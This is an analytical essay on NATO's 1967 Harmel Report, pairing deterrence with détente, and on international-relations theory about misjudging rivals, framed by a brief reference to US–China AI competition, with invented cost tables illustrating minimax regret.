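# The 1967 Harmel Report's pairing of deterrence and détente as a hedge in US–China AI competition

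## What NATO decided in 1967 and why

The Harmel Report, officially titled *The Future Tasks of the Alliance*, is a short policy statement that NATO's fifteen member governments approved in Brussels on 14 December 1967. It is named after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who proposed the study behind it. Its central claim, in the fifth of its seventeen paragraphs, is that military security and a policy of détente are "not contradictory but complementary".

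Deterrence means dissuading a rival from attack or pressure by making it expect to fail or lose too much. Détente means deliberately easing tension with a rival that remains a rival. In 1967 NATO's rival was the Soviet Union, which led the Warsaw Pact, an alliance of East European states. The two policies are hard to combine because governments must persuade voters both that the rival is dangerous enough to justify military spending and that it might keep an agreement. The NATO governments committed themselves to pursuing both at once, as much because of quarrels among themselves as because of the Soviet Union.

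### The crisis of 1966 and 1967

In March 1966, French president Charles de Gaulle told Lyndon Johnson in the *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* that France would leave NATO's integrated commands, the joint headquarters that were to direct allied troops in a war. He also wanted to regain full control of French territory, where allied forces had bases. Unless East–West relations changed fundamentally in the next three years, France would stay in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 and fight beside its allies against unprovoked aggression. NATO still had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, where the ministers approved the Harmel Report at their first meeting in the new building.

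De Gaulle's three years ran to 1969, when Article 13 of the treaty would first allow any member to leave on one year's notice. Bagnato's *NATO in the mid-1960s* draws on the diaries of Manlio Brosio, the Italian diplomat who was then NATO's secretary general. After talking with de Gaulle in September 1964, Brosio had the impression that France would quit the treaty in 1969. The American ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, thought he was wrong, because de Gaulle had always separated the treaty from the military organisation built on it. Some people feared that NATO as a whole would end in 1969. NATO's *Harmel Report*, an official history on the alliance's website, calls that fear unjustified, since Article 13 let a single member leave and kept the treaty in force for the rest.

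Germany was a harder problem, because there détente itself was the source of mistrust. The country had been divided since the late 1940s into a western state, now in NATO, and a communist eastern one, now in the Warsaw Pact. The government in Bonn treated reunification as the precondition for normal relations with the East. As Rynning (2017) explains in *The divide*, it had refused since 1955 to open diplomatic relations with countries that recognised East Germany. Any ally that made a deal with Moscow based on existing borders would therefore be acting against Bonn's interests. Brosio saw the American talks with Moscow on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the same way. He expected them to deny West Germany nuclear weapons without settling Germany's division, and he worried that a West German government that felt abandoned would make its own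 deal with the Soviets.

NATO governments also worried about public support. After the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, many Europeans came to think that the worst danger was past. The historian Lawrence Kaplan also points to the Vietnam War. By 1967 most of the allies opposed it, largely because they thought it was drawing American troops and money away from Europe, while Washington hoped that better relations with Moscow would help it get out. The CIA's *The Harmel Study* (1967), a secret memorandum written a week before the ministers approved the report, said that no government doubted the alliance was still necessary as a military deterrent. But many thought that voters, especially young people, no longer understood why, so they wanted the management of détente to be a second rationale for NATO. Bozo's *Détente versus Alliance* (1998) calls the episode fundamentally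 a crisis of legitimacy.

Brosio disliked the exercise from the start. When the Belgian representative explained that the study should work out which mission to find for NATO, Brosio wrote in his diary, "As if it needed to be found." His objection was serious, because an alliance that publicly asks whether it has a purpose lends some weight to people who say it has none. But the doubts already existed, and elected governments could hardly ignore them. CIA analysts described the aim more bluntly than any minister did in public, saying that the allies wanted to "resell" NATO to European voters before 1969.

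The drafting took a year. Ministers accepted Harmel's proposal in December 1966, and from April 1967 four subgroups worked on East–West relations, relations among the allies, defence policy and events outside the treaty area. France took part but grew increasingly irritated. Its foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, complained that an academic study was becoming a set of principles and recommendations, and its representative at NATO rejected one summary of the subgroups' work as unacceptable even as a starting point for discussion. In late November the negotiators needed twelve hours to produce a text for the ministers, and it still contained alternative wordings for the disputed passages.

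CIA analysts quoted parts of that draft, which show what the last round of bargaining removed. In one sentence, favoured by the other fourteen members, the way to peace in Europe was "not to dissolve existing groupings but to use them constructively". The analysts read it as an attack on de Gaulle, who wanted both blocs to fade away. The approved text keeps only the part about using the alliance constructively. The draft also described NATO as a "central clearing house" for the exchange of views, and the approved text omits "central". Brosio thought the result insipid but admitted that it avoided a showdown with France and gave the alliance a programme it could live with.

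### The two functions and their order

Paragraph 5 gives the alliance two functions. The first, the strength track, requires the allies to stay united and keep "adequate military strength", so that a rival is discouraged from attacking them or using "other forms of pressure". If deterrence fails, they must defend one another's territory. The mention of pressure extends this task beyond invasion to threats and ultimatums, such as those over West Berlin, the western-held part of the city, deep inside East Germany. The second, the dialogue track, is to seek agreements and contacts with the East, and a more stable relationship in which the two sides could settle the political issues behind their confrontation.

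NATO's ministers argued that détente depended on deterrence. The allies would keep enough military capability "to assure the balance of forces", creating a climate of stability, security and confidence in which the alliance could pursue détente, its second function. The ministers therefore considered collective defence "the necessary condition" for policies aimed at relaxing tension, but they did not claim that military strength would produce agreement by itself. Jamie Shea, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity for the Atlantic Council, argues that governments that feel safe from attack can negotiate with more confidence.

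Historians disagree about how much weight the report gave to defence and to détente. Kaplan describes it as expressing the views of the smaller members, who wanted the two to rank equally, and notes that American policymakers never accepted that equality. Rynning thinks the text puts defence first, though subtly and with openings for diplomacy. The wording better supports Rynning, since paragraph 5 makes defence a condition of détente but not the reverse.

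The ministers called defence and détente complementary but explained only how defence helped détente. Détente could also help defence, since voters who wanted it would more readily pay for an alliance that was pursuing it. *Useful Principles*, a Berlin Policy Journal essay for the report's fiftieth anniversary, argues that without credible diplomacy the political will to pay for defence and stand by allies might have weakened. The CIA memorandum shows that governments were thinking along these lines at the time, though they left the point out of the report.

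The ministers set only one standard for how much military strength NATO needed, a "balance of forces," and gave no figures. This standard did not call for superiority, but it ruled out unilateral cuts made in the hope that Moscow would follow. In the same paragraph, the ministers judged that instability in Europe still prevented even a balanced reduction by both sides.

### Consultation, Germany and the long process

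If fifteen governments pursued détente, each with its own interests in Moscow, the Soviet Union could deal with them one at a time. De Gaulle had visited Moscow in the summer of 1966 and had since talked of a Franco-Soviet agreement over Europe. Bonn wanted to control its own Eastern policy, and Washington was negotiating with the Soviets over nuclear weapons. Paragraph 7 of the Harmel Report addressed this risk by stating that each ally should play its full part in improving relations with the East, but that détente "must not be allowed to split the Alliance". The allies would consult earlier and more frankly, and would have the best chance of success if they kept to "parallel courses".

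The same paragraph opens with a concession to France that sovereign states need not subordinate their policies to a collective decision. Paul-Henri Spaak, a former secretary general who led the subgroup on relations among the allies, had called for a "common policy", and the French had opposed him with Danish and Canadian support. The governments therefore promised to tell each other what they were doing but kept the right to act on their own. This was a weak commitment for an alliance that feared being divided, but France probably would not have signed without the concession.

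The ministers were firmer on Germany. In paragraph 8 they ruled out any "final and stable settlement in Europe" without a solution of the German question, and they required any settlement to end the barriers between East and West. They also expressed a cautious hope that Eastern governments might eventually see the advantages of a peaceful settlement.

Paragraph 9 allowed West Germany and the governments more eager for détente to sign the same document. Rynning distinguishes two understandings of détente that divided them. In the first, détente is a means, and small steps that lower tension gradually open the way to change. In the second, it is an end, a new order that begins only when all the pieces, including German unity, are in place. West Germany held the second view and resisted the first through most of the negotiations, giving in on the idea of an East–West conference only at the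 very end. The ministers agreed that the relaxation of tensions "is not the final goal" but part of a long-term process, and that the ultimate purpose was a just and lasting peaceful order in Europe with appropriate security guarantees. This wording let governments take small steps if they wanted to and gave West Germany written assurance that those steps would not count as the settlement.

In paragraph 13, the allies undertook to intensify their studies of disarmament and practical arms control measures, "including the possibility of balanced force reductions". Arms control was the one area where a single policy could serve both deterrence and détente, because proportional cuts by both sides would reduce tension and cost while preserving the balance of forces in paragraph 5. Foy Kohler, the American official who led the subgroup on defence, had wanted a permanent NATO committee on arms control.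 According to the CIA, only France opposed it. The approved text mentions studies but no committee.

### What strength meant: flexible response

Two days before ministers approved the Harmel Report, NATO adopted a new military strategy. The strategy was secret, and the alliance's official history treats the public report as a way of conveying the strategy's spirit. All fifteen governments approved the report, but the strategy came from the Defence Planning Committee, where France no longer sat.

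NATO's earlier strategy, massive retaliation, had threatened to answer aggression by using nuclear weapons early and on a large scale. The threat lost credibility as Soviet nuclear forces grew, because carrying it out would invite a nuclear attack on American cities. De Gaulle doubted that any American president would do it. The obvious remedy was stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces. Macintyre, in *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of 'flexible response'*, explains why this particularly alarmed West Germany, which would be the battlefield in a conventional war and could not contemplate a failure of deterrence either. The resulting strategy, flexible response, was a compromise.

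NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) set out the aim of arranging forces so that the Warsaw Pact would conclude that an attack had too small a chance of success "and that fatal risks could be involved". The strategy sought to deter the Pact through the prospect of both failure and unacceptable losses. It relied on a visible determination to act together, a recognisable ability to respond at any level of attack, and enough flexibility that the attacker could not predict the response with confidence.

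If an attack came anyway, NATO had three types of response:

| Response | What NATO would do | Attacks it was meant to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct defence | Defeat the attack at the level the enemy has chosen, physically preventing him from taking what he wants | Covert action, incursions and limited attacks |
| Deliberate escalation | Raise the scope and intensity of the fighting in controlled steps, for instance by opening another front, firing a nuclear weapon as a demonstration or striking selected military targets | More ambitious attacks |
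| General nuclear response | Launch massive nuclear strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and cities | Major nuclear attack, and the ultimate deterrent to the rest |

In any attack short of a major nuclear one, NATO would begin with direct defence and escalate if that failed. It kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. The planners called the threat of escalation the main deterrent to such attacks because they expected that NATO might face larger conventional forces. American and allied strategic nuclear forces had to be able to do catastrophic damage to Soviet society even after a surprise attack, but the planners acknowledged that they saw no way to prevent similar damage to the West.

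One passage in the strategy explains why the middle of this range mattered so much. NATO's planners wrote that if the alliance could not deal with the whole spectrum of aggression, the Warsaw Pact might try a limited attack under the cover of Soviet nuclear weapons. It would seize something quickly, then call for negotiations to keep what it had taken without a wider war. When a state's defences are weak, an opponent can use an offer of talks as part of an attack in this way, which is a more concrete reason for putting defence first than any in the public report.

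The planners also thought that weeks or even months of rising political tension would probably precede an attack, and they wanted reserves ready to use that time. But they refused to count on this warning, because building the alliance's forces around that probability "would involve considerable risk". The strategy therefore called for combat-ready forces already in place near the front, with reinforcements behind them, and a better political climate did not reduce this requirement.

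The strategy left the number of troops and aircraft required to a companion document on measures. "Adequate" strength meant forces able to carry out all three responses, and the allies could go on arguing about the numbers. The official history credits this looseness with keeping the strategy valid until the end of the Cold War.

### What the ministers left open

The ministers set no timetable. They told NATO's permanent council to carry out the follow-up "in the years ahead", and paragraph 12 commits the allies to prepare for a time when fruitful discussions with the East "may be possible". Because the policy had no deadlines for results, it could not plainly fail by any particular date.

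The Harmel Report set no test of Soviet conduct. It described Soviet and East European policies as evolving in a way that gave ground for hope, but did not specify which actions would confirm or refute that hope. A government could cite the text to argue for more talks or more tanks in response to either a new Soviet missile or a new Soviet offer.

The report's most serious omission is a rule for when deterrence or détente should yield to the other. Paragraph 5 gives defence a general priority by making it the necessary condition, but does not say how to decide particular cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, détente in its most practical form, presented such a case while the report was being drafted. Brosio told an American official in November 1966 that an "indiscriminate policy of détente" could not be squared with Germany's place in the alliance. If he was right, the talks with Moscow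 were weakening the political solidarity that deterrence required. The ministers called the two policies complementary but did not try to settle that dispute. A more specific text would very likely have found fewer signatures, given how France treated every specific recommendation and how little Bonn and Washington agreed on Germany.

US policy toward China on artificial intelligence (AI) has the same two parts. Since 2022 Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips to keep its lead in the computing power that AI systems need. It has also talked with Beijing about the dangers of AI, and in November 2024 the two presidents jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

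## When strength plus diplomacy protects against misjudging a rival

The NATO ministers called defence and détente complementary without explaining when that would be true. It depends partly on what kind of rival a government faces, which it seldom knows for certain. A hostile rival will expand or attack if it expects to succeed, whatever reassurance it gets. A security-seeking rival arms mainly from fear and would accept restraint if it felt safe. The two can look alike from outside because both build weapons, call them defensive, and complain about the other side's. A government can therefore err by making concessions to a hostile rival or by frightening a security-seeking one.

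### Two opposite errors

The American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how misjudging a rival leads to war in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). This account follows *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the book.

In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, expecting them to satisfy its rival. The rival believes its threats produced the concessions, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the state finally resists, the rival thinks it is bluffing, goes too far and sets off a war. The lesson is to stand firm early. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until two countries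 with only minor differences are close to war. The lesson here is to conciliate. Applying either lesson to the wrong rival can be disastrous.

Governments often miss the start of a spiral because they assume the rival knows they mean no harm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on NATO's founding treaty. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, testified that the treaty had no target except armed aggression. He said any nation that claimed otherwise should remember the biblical warning that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was proof of guilt, even if it came from fear rather than aggressive intent.

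The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. But Jervis argued that leaders who are alert to the dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for an insecure defender of the status quo. British leaders in the 1930s expected Hitler to be content with limited corrections of legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, and their policy would have suited a Germany with such limited aims.

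A government choosing between the models has to ask both what the rival wants and how it sees itself. According to the MIT handout, some aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. Firmness can outrage them as much as it would an innocent state, so conciliating them may be safer. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, adds that there are several kinds of spirals with different causes and solutions, and criticises Jervis for never spelling out what a spiral consists of.

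Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, objected that the deterrence and spiral models leave out an important kind of rival. The deterrence model assumes a state that feels secure but is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. The spiral model assumes a state that is insecure but not greedy. But a state can be both greedy and insecure. Threats may deter such a rival but make it more afraid, while concessions may reassure it but encourage its ambitions. A defender then has reason to combine firm and cooperative policies even if it has judged the rival correctly.

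Glaser noted that a different argument, which he found in Jervis's 1976 book, can lead to the same policies. In that argument, the government does not know which model applies, so it designs a policy that allows for the uncertainty. The difference matters for the Harmel Report because combining deterrence and détente insures governments against misjudging a rival only if they choose the combination because they are unsure about that rival.

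### Learning which rival it is

Talks would be most useful if they revealed which kind of rival a government faced. Words alone are weak evidence, because a hostile rival can claim to want peace too. Kydd studied when actions can give better evidence in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his models, each side is unsure whether the other seeks security or expansion, and trust is the belief that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

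Kydd's answer is the costly signal, a step that exposes the state taking it to some risk or loss, such as withdrawing troops from a border. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The risk or loss must be large enough that a hostile state would not fake the signal to gain more later, but small enough that a security-seeking state will accept it.

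Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. They found strong support for the direction of the effects, but this does not show that well-meaning players reliably end up cooperating. The players also did not have to worry about losing a war.

Ordinary diplomacy may also convey some information. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models how a state may react once it concludes that another is hostile, by finding new allies, arming, mobilising, striking first or trying to drain the other's resources. In this model, even words alone can change how others judge a state's intentions. A plausible reason is that a government that makes a threat risks provoking those reactions, so it has some motive not to threaten idly.

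### What makes a policy a hedge

A hedge is a policy that gives up some gain in the expected case to avoid a large loss if the expectation is wrong. Homeowners hedge when they buy insurance against a fire that will probably never come. A government that expects a security-seeking rival can hedge by spending money on forces it may not need. If it expects a hostile rival, it can hedge by putting effort and limited concessions into talks it expects to fail.

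Governments also combine firmness and diplomacy for reasons other than hedging. Suppose one party in a coalition wants a bigger army, another wants an arms treaty, and the cabinet funds half of each. Both parties may be certain about the rival, and they can reach this compromise without anyone checking whether the smaller measures would still deter or reassure the rival. Such a compromise may protect the country, but only by luck. A government designing a hedge would check how the combined policy performs against each kind of rival.

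Linkage means exchanging concessions on one issue for concessions on another, such as trade for restraint in a regional war. A government that uses its military strength this way has to be prepared to give some of it up for a large enough concession. A government that is hedging holds its strength in case the rival is hostile, so it keeps that strength when talks go well, at least until it has good evidence about the rival's aims. It also keeps talking when the rival misbehaves over something unrelated.

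Tit-for-tat is a rule for repeated dealings in which a government cooperates first, then copies the other side's last move. It responds to moves the rival has already made, while a hedge has to protect a government before the rival has revealed anything. Tit-for-tat works well when each move is small and visible, but it fails if the rival's first betrayal is decisive, because the victim has no chance to respond. Another weakness, which Glaser also mentions, is misreading. If one side mistakes a routine exercise for preparations to attack and punishes the other, the other punishes it in return, and the retaliation may continue long after the mistake.

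### An example with invented costs

In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been in the situation that actually occurred. Under the minimax regret rule, a government chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely the rival is to be hostile, which makes it attractive to a government that distrusts its own estimate.

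The next table uses invented scores for harm, where 10 is a catastrophe. Strength alone leads to little harm if the rival is hostile, because it deters them, but to much more if the rival only seeks security, because it brings an arms race and the loss of cooperation. Diplomacy alone does no harm with a security-seeking rival but is disastrous with a hostile one.

| Policy | Cost against a hostile rival | Cost against a security-seeking rival | Largest regret |
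|---|---|---|---|
| Strength only | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Diplomacy only | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the rival is hostile, strength only is the best choice, with a loss of 2. Diplomacy only has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8, and combining the two has a regret of 3 − 2 = 1. If the rival seeks security, diplomacy only is the best choice, with a loss of 0. Strength only then has a regret of 6, and the combination has a regret of 2. The combination is never the best policy against either rival, but its largest regret is 2, compared with 6 for strength only and 8 for diplomacy only.

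A government that is willing to estimate probabilities can compare expected costs instead. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is hostile. The expected costs are then:

- Strength only: 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*
- Diplomacy only: 10*p*
- Both: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Pairing strength with diplomacy is the best of the three options when *p*, the chance that the rival is hostile, is between 2/9 (about 0.22) and 0.8. Below that range diplomacy alone is better, and above it strength alone is better. The pairing can therefore protect against even a large misjudgment of a rival. A government that puts the chance of hostility at 30 percent when a better-informed observer would put it at 70 percent still chooses correctly. But a government with good reason to think hostility 90 percent likely should put its effort into strength.

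This argument depends on the low figures in the bottom row, where a government that combines strength and diplomacy gets nearly all the protection of strength against one kind of rival and most of the benefit of diplomacy against the other. NATO's ministers assumed something similar when they called the two policies complementary.

### How the pairing loses its advantage

Suppose the talks weaken the government, either because it cuts forces to keep negotiations going or because its allies drift apart. The pairing's loss against a hostile rival then rises from 3 to 9, and its largest regret rises to 7. The strength-only policy, whose largest regret is 6, becomes the better choice. The pairing does even worse by expected loss, because no value of *p* makes it the best policy.

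Now suppose the opposite failure, in which the talks don't affect the forces, but the forces alarm a security-seeking rival so much that the talks achieve nothing. The pairing's loss against that rival rises from 2 to 6, so its largest regret is 6, the same as for strength only. Since strength only also has a smaller loss against a hostile rival, the government gains nothing from talking.

Partial failures narrow the range in which the pairing is worthwhile before they abolish it:

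| What happens to the pairing | Its cost against a hostile rival | Its cost against a security-seeking rival | Its largest regret | Chance of hostility for which it is the cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts work | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 to 0.80 |
| Strength spoils some of the talks | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| The government corrects course too late half the time | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
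| Talks erode strength | 9 | 2 | 7 | None |
| Strength defeats the talks | 3 | 6 | 6 | None |

In the row on late correction, the assumed loss against a hostile rival is 3 if a government reacts in time and 9 if it reacts too late, so the average is 6 if both are equally likely. Pairing deterrence with détente still has the smallest maximum regret, but it would have the lowest average loss only if the government could estimate the rival fairly accurately.

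Minimax regret can also mislead. If the pairing produced a loss of 7.5 against a hostile rival and 2 against a security-seeking one, its largest regret would be 5.5, just below the 6 for strength only. But it would never have the lowest expected loss, however likely the rival was to be hostile. A government that uses the rule because it distrusts probabilities may therefore choose a policy that no estimate of the rival's intentions would justify.

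### The four conditions

These failures suggest that the pairing works as a hedge only if a government has enough strength, its talks do not weaken that strength, its strength does not cause the talks to fail, and it has time to correct course. The first two conditions affect the harm from misjudging a hostile rival, and the third affects the harm from misjudging a security-seeking one. Time matters in both cases because the government may need to arm faster or to relax.

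If a hostile rival can win despite the government's forces, adding diplomacy changes little and the loss rises toward 10. Schaub (2009) describes the target of deterrence as comparing the expected value of complying with that of defying, so how much strength is enough depends on the rival's calculation. Superiority is not always necessary. Jervis argued that states that can afford to be cheated, or that a surprise attack cannot destroy, have "a margin of time and error", so they can wait to see what a rival does and do not have to match every increase in its arms.

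A government can only guess at its rival's calculation, and fear pushes the guess upward. Jervis compared France and Britain after the First World War. France demanded a great deal of security, which may have caused needless German hostility in the 1920s. Britain demanded less and ended up trying to conciliate an aggressor. Jervis concluded that it is hard to say how much security a state should seek. "Enough strength" is therefore a poor guide to a defence budget, and generals can always cite it to justify a larger one. But the standard does rule out relying on talks to make up for forces that a hostile rival would expect to defeat.

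**Talks that do not weaken strength.** Concessions are most dangerous when they add to the rival's power. Giving away land, industry or technology may let the rival take things it could not have taken before. According to the MIT handout, the rival then demands more because it is able to take more. Concessions to a strong state are also riskier than concessions to a weak one, because the strong state is more likely to think its threats won them. Conceding a claim that both sides regard as legitimate does less harm because it sets a narrower precedent.

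A critic could reply that this condition leaves nothing to negotiate, since a rival has little reason to bargain with a government that will not limit anything it values militarily. Some agreements avoid this problem by restraining attack more than defence. Jervis's example is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could not expect to beat the American fleet far from home, and the Americans would have found it harder to attack Japan. But the Philippines, then under American rule, remained exposed to a Japanese attack. Even this well-designed bargain weakened the United States somewhat, so a government can ask only that its loss be small and that the rival give up something comparable.

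To be strong without undermining talks, a government needs forces that protect it without threatening its rival. Jervis defined a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep the enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land, and gave fortifications as the clearest case. Where such forces are enough, two security-seeking states can both be safe, and each can tell from what the other builds that it wants security too.

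Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. A weapon, he said, was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Even fortifications can serve aggression. In 1936, by Churchill's account, the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered the sceptics that practical people could still see that some weapons were clearly offensive or defensive, even without a precise dividing line. His reply is convincing for forts and long-range bombers, but much less so for the many weapons in between.

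Kydd's result implies that the strength that makes it safe for a hedging government to offer cooperation also makes the offer less convincing. A signal reassures a rival because sending it is risky, and a government that keeps full protection against betrayal risks very little. Its offers may be sincere, but a hostile government with the same protection could make them too, so a wary rival learns little from them. The hedging government can solve this problem only by accepting some real exposure, in an area where betrayal would hurt but would not be fatal.

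In a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public, Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that people took another state's aggressive actions as proof of deep hostility but were sceptical of its friendlier signals. The survey cannot establish whether officials in a rival capital react the same way, but if they do, they will find a policy's show of strength more convincing than its offer of dialogue. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) argue that hedging has become so widespread and entrenched that it feeds the uncertainty and mistrust it responds to. Their point is about many states hedging at once, which a table with one government and one rival cannot capture.

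Pairing strength with diplomacy limits the harm from misjudging a rival only if the government notices what kind of rival it has and adjusts before the loss becomes irreversible. Jervis contrasted Britain with Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. Governments can gain time by dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each betrayal is visible and does little damage. Inspections also help, as do long lead times for offensive weapons, because a state that has to build them before attacking gives its neighbours some warning.

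But warnings are useful only if leaders read them correctly. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it needed more weapons. He was right to ask, but by then Hitler had already taken Austria and the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia.

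The same kind of inference can also go wrong. At the London naval conference of 1930, a Japanese spokesman argued that the United States seemed to want to keep the possibility of attack, because it insisted on limiting Japan's heavy cruisers to 60 percent of the American number instead of 70. The two cases look similar on paper, so such evidence seldom settles an argument within a government. Learning over time does not guarantee escape from a bad relationship either. Acemoglu and a co-author (2023) analysed a repeated security dilemma in which each side gradually learns about the other, and found that the possible outcomes include conflict spirals, traps and cycles.

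### Rivals whose aims change

The example assumes that the rival is either hostile or security-seeking and stays that way. Glaser treated greed and insecurity as matters of degree, and where a rival falls on each scale can affect which policy is best. A bigger problem is that the rival's aims may change during the policy, or because of it. Jervis pointed out that even leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors, and that new opportunities may arise. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he typically stressed that most game theory takes for granted what drives behaviour, such as what the players want and how they see each other.

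Glaser described how a state's policy can change its rival's aims by shifting the balance between hard-liners and moderates in the rival's government. Competitive policies generally help the hard-liners, who can cite them as evidence of a foreign threat. The exception is when moderates can persuade their colleagues that their own country's earlier aggressiveness provoked the response. Glaser doubted that they could sustain this argument for long unless the other state soon rewarded restraint. On this account, a state can be firm with a divided rival if it also responds quickly when the moderates win an internal dispute. If it responds too slowly, it may help make the rival as hostile as it feared.

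The table of invented costs cannot represent a policy that makes a peaceful rival hostile. It gives a strength-only policy a cost of 6 against a security-seeking rival and 2 against a hostile one, so a government that frightened a peaceful neighbour into hostility would appear better off by 4. The 6 includes the cooperation that the government missed, and the table stops counting that loss once the neighbour has turned hostile. The figures are good only for comparing policies against the same type of rival.

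One way to answer the objection that two types of rival are too few is to add two whose aims depend on how they are treated. The first turns hostile only if threatened. Against it, again with invented numbers, strength alone leads to a loss of 8, diplomacy alone to 0 and the pairing to 2. The second turns hostile only if it sees an easy victory, and the losses, in the same order, are 6, 10 and 2. Across all four rivals, strength alone and diplomacy alone each have a largest regret of 8, while the pairing's is still 2. The objection therefore does not defeat the case for the pairing, and in this version the added rivals strengthen it.

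The conditions for strength plus diplomacy to work are now harder to meet. Forces that are too weak may tempt a rival that would otherwise have stayed peaceful, and forces that are too threatening may turn a frightened rival into an enemy. Evidence about the rival also goes out of date. A rising state may cooperate because it is still too weak to do otherwise, so other governments can learn little from its good behaviour about what it will want once it is strong.

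## Whether the report's authors meant it as a hedge

The Harmel Report was a deliberate hedge if the governments behind it paired defence with détente because they were unsure what the Soviet Union wanted. Some were unsure, and NATO's military planners reasoned in 1967 much as a hedging government would. But most governments also had reasons for the pairing that had little to do with Soviet intentions, and those reasons explain more of the text that ministers approved.

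### The rapporteurs and their reports

In December 1966 Harmel asked the other foreign ministers for an analysis of the past twenty years and their effect on the alliance's aims and methods. According to NATO's administrative history of the study, a Special Group under Brosio then had to examine "the development of political events as it affects the purposes of the Alliance" and the resulting tasks, a mandate that did not name the Soviet Union.

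After five private sessions in March 1967, the group divided the work among four subgroups, each with one or two rapporteurs who wrote its report. CIA analysts summarised the results in December:

| Subject | Rapporteur | Main proposals | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–West relations | Adam Watson of the British Foreign Office and Klaus Schütz of the West German foreign ministry | Contacts with the East by single governments and by several together; urgent study of what European settlement to seek; no new NATO machinery | Norway, Denmark, Britain and Canada had wanted NATO to develop moves toward a settlement |
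| Relations among the allies | Paul-Henri Spaak | A common policy on current issues | France, with Danish and Canadian support |
| Defence | Foy Kohler | Balanced force reductions by both sides; a permanent arms control committee | France opposed the committee; Norway and Denmark joined it in complaining that he had played down the prospects for détente |
| Events outside the treaty area | C.L. Patijn, a Dutch professor of international relations | Common policies there too | France and at least five others |

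Each rapporteur was personally responsible for his report, which committed neither his subgroup nor the Special Group. The CIA analysts found some of the results "very subjective", so the reports are better evidence of the five rapporteurs' views than of the fifteen governments' views. Politics also affected the choice of rapporteurs. The Scandinavians objected to having a West German write about East–West relations, so Watson was appointed alongside Schütz as a compromise.

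This division of labour put détente in one subgroup and defence in another, and neither was responsible for working out how the two would affect each other. The rapporteurs met in July at Königswinter, near Bonn, to harmonise their work. According to NATO's files, Watson had drafted a paper beforehand on basic ideas that could underlie all four reports. The rapporteurs did not compare their findings until October, two months before the ministers had to approve a report.

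### What the allies believed about Soviet aims

Watson's subgroup asked what the Soviet Union wanted. When it first met, on 18 April 1967, Watson requested Brosio's views, and Brosio replied the next day with a questionnaire on Soviet foreign policy and Europe. The Danes and the Dutch commented on the questions in writing, according to the document list in *Future Tasks of the Alliance*, NATO's online archive of the study. A government certain of Soviet intentions would have had little use for this exercise. But Brosio distrusted indiscriminate détente, so he also had another reason to keep Soviet conduct under discussion. Spaak seemed surer of Soviet aims, warning in his report that Communism "has renounced none of its aims".

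The foreign ministers disagreed about Moscow when they met in Luxembourg that June. Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, reported in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* that the Scandinavians, Canadians and British were the most hopeful that the Soviets wanted peace, and the Germans, Dutch and Greeks were the most sceptical. Israel had just defeated Arab armies that Moscow had equipped, and Cleveland thought ministers across the range of opinion had become more pessimistic. Those who spoke hopefully of détente felt obliged to stress the deterrent too. Even the French, who had been arguing that détente made integrated Western strength irrelevant, now credited Western defences with encouraging the Soviets to coexist peacefully.

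Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, was sceptical, but he told the meeting that Bonn would persist in a gradual rapprochement with the East. Both he and the hopeful ministers who wanted a deterrent were acting as hedgers would. They may also have been speaking diplomatically, since ministers who hoped for détente had good reason to mention defence once the mood had turned gloomy. Cleveland welcomed the new mood as realism, so he may have exaggerated it.

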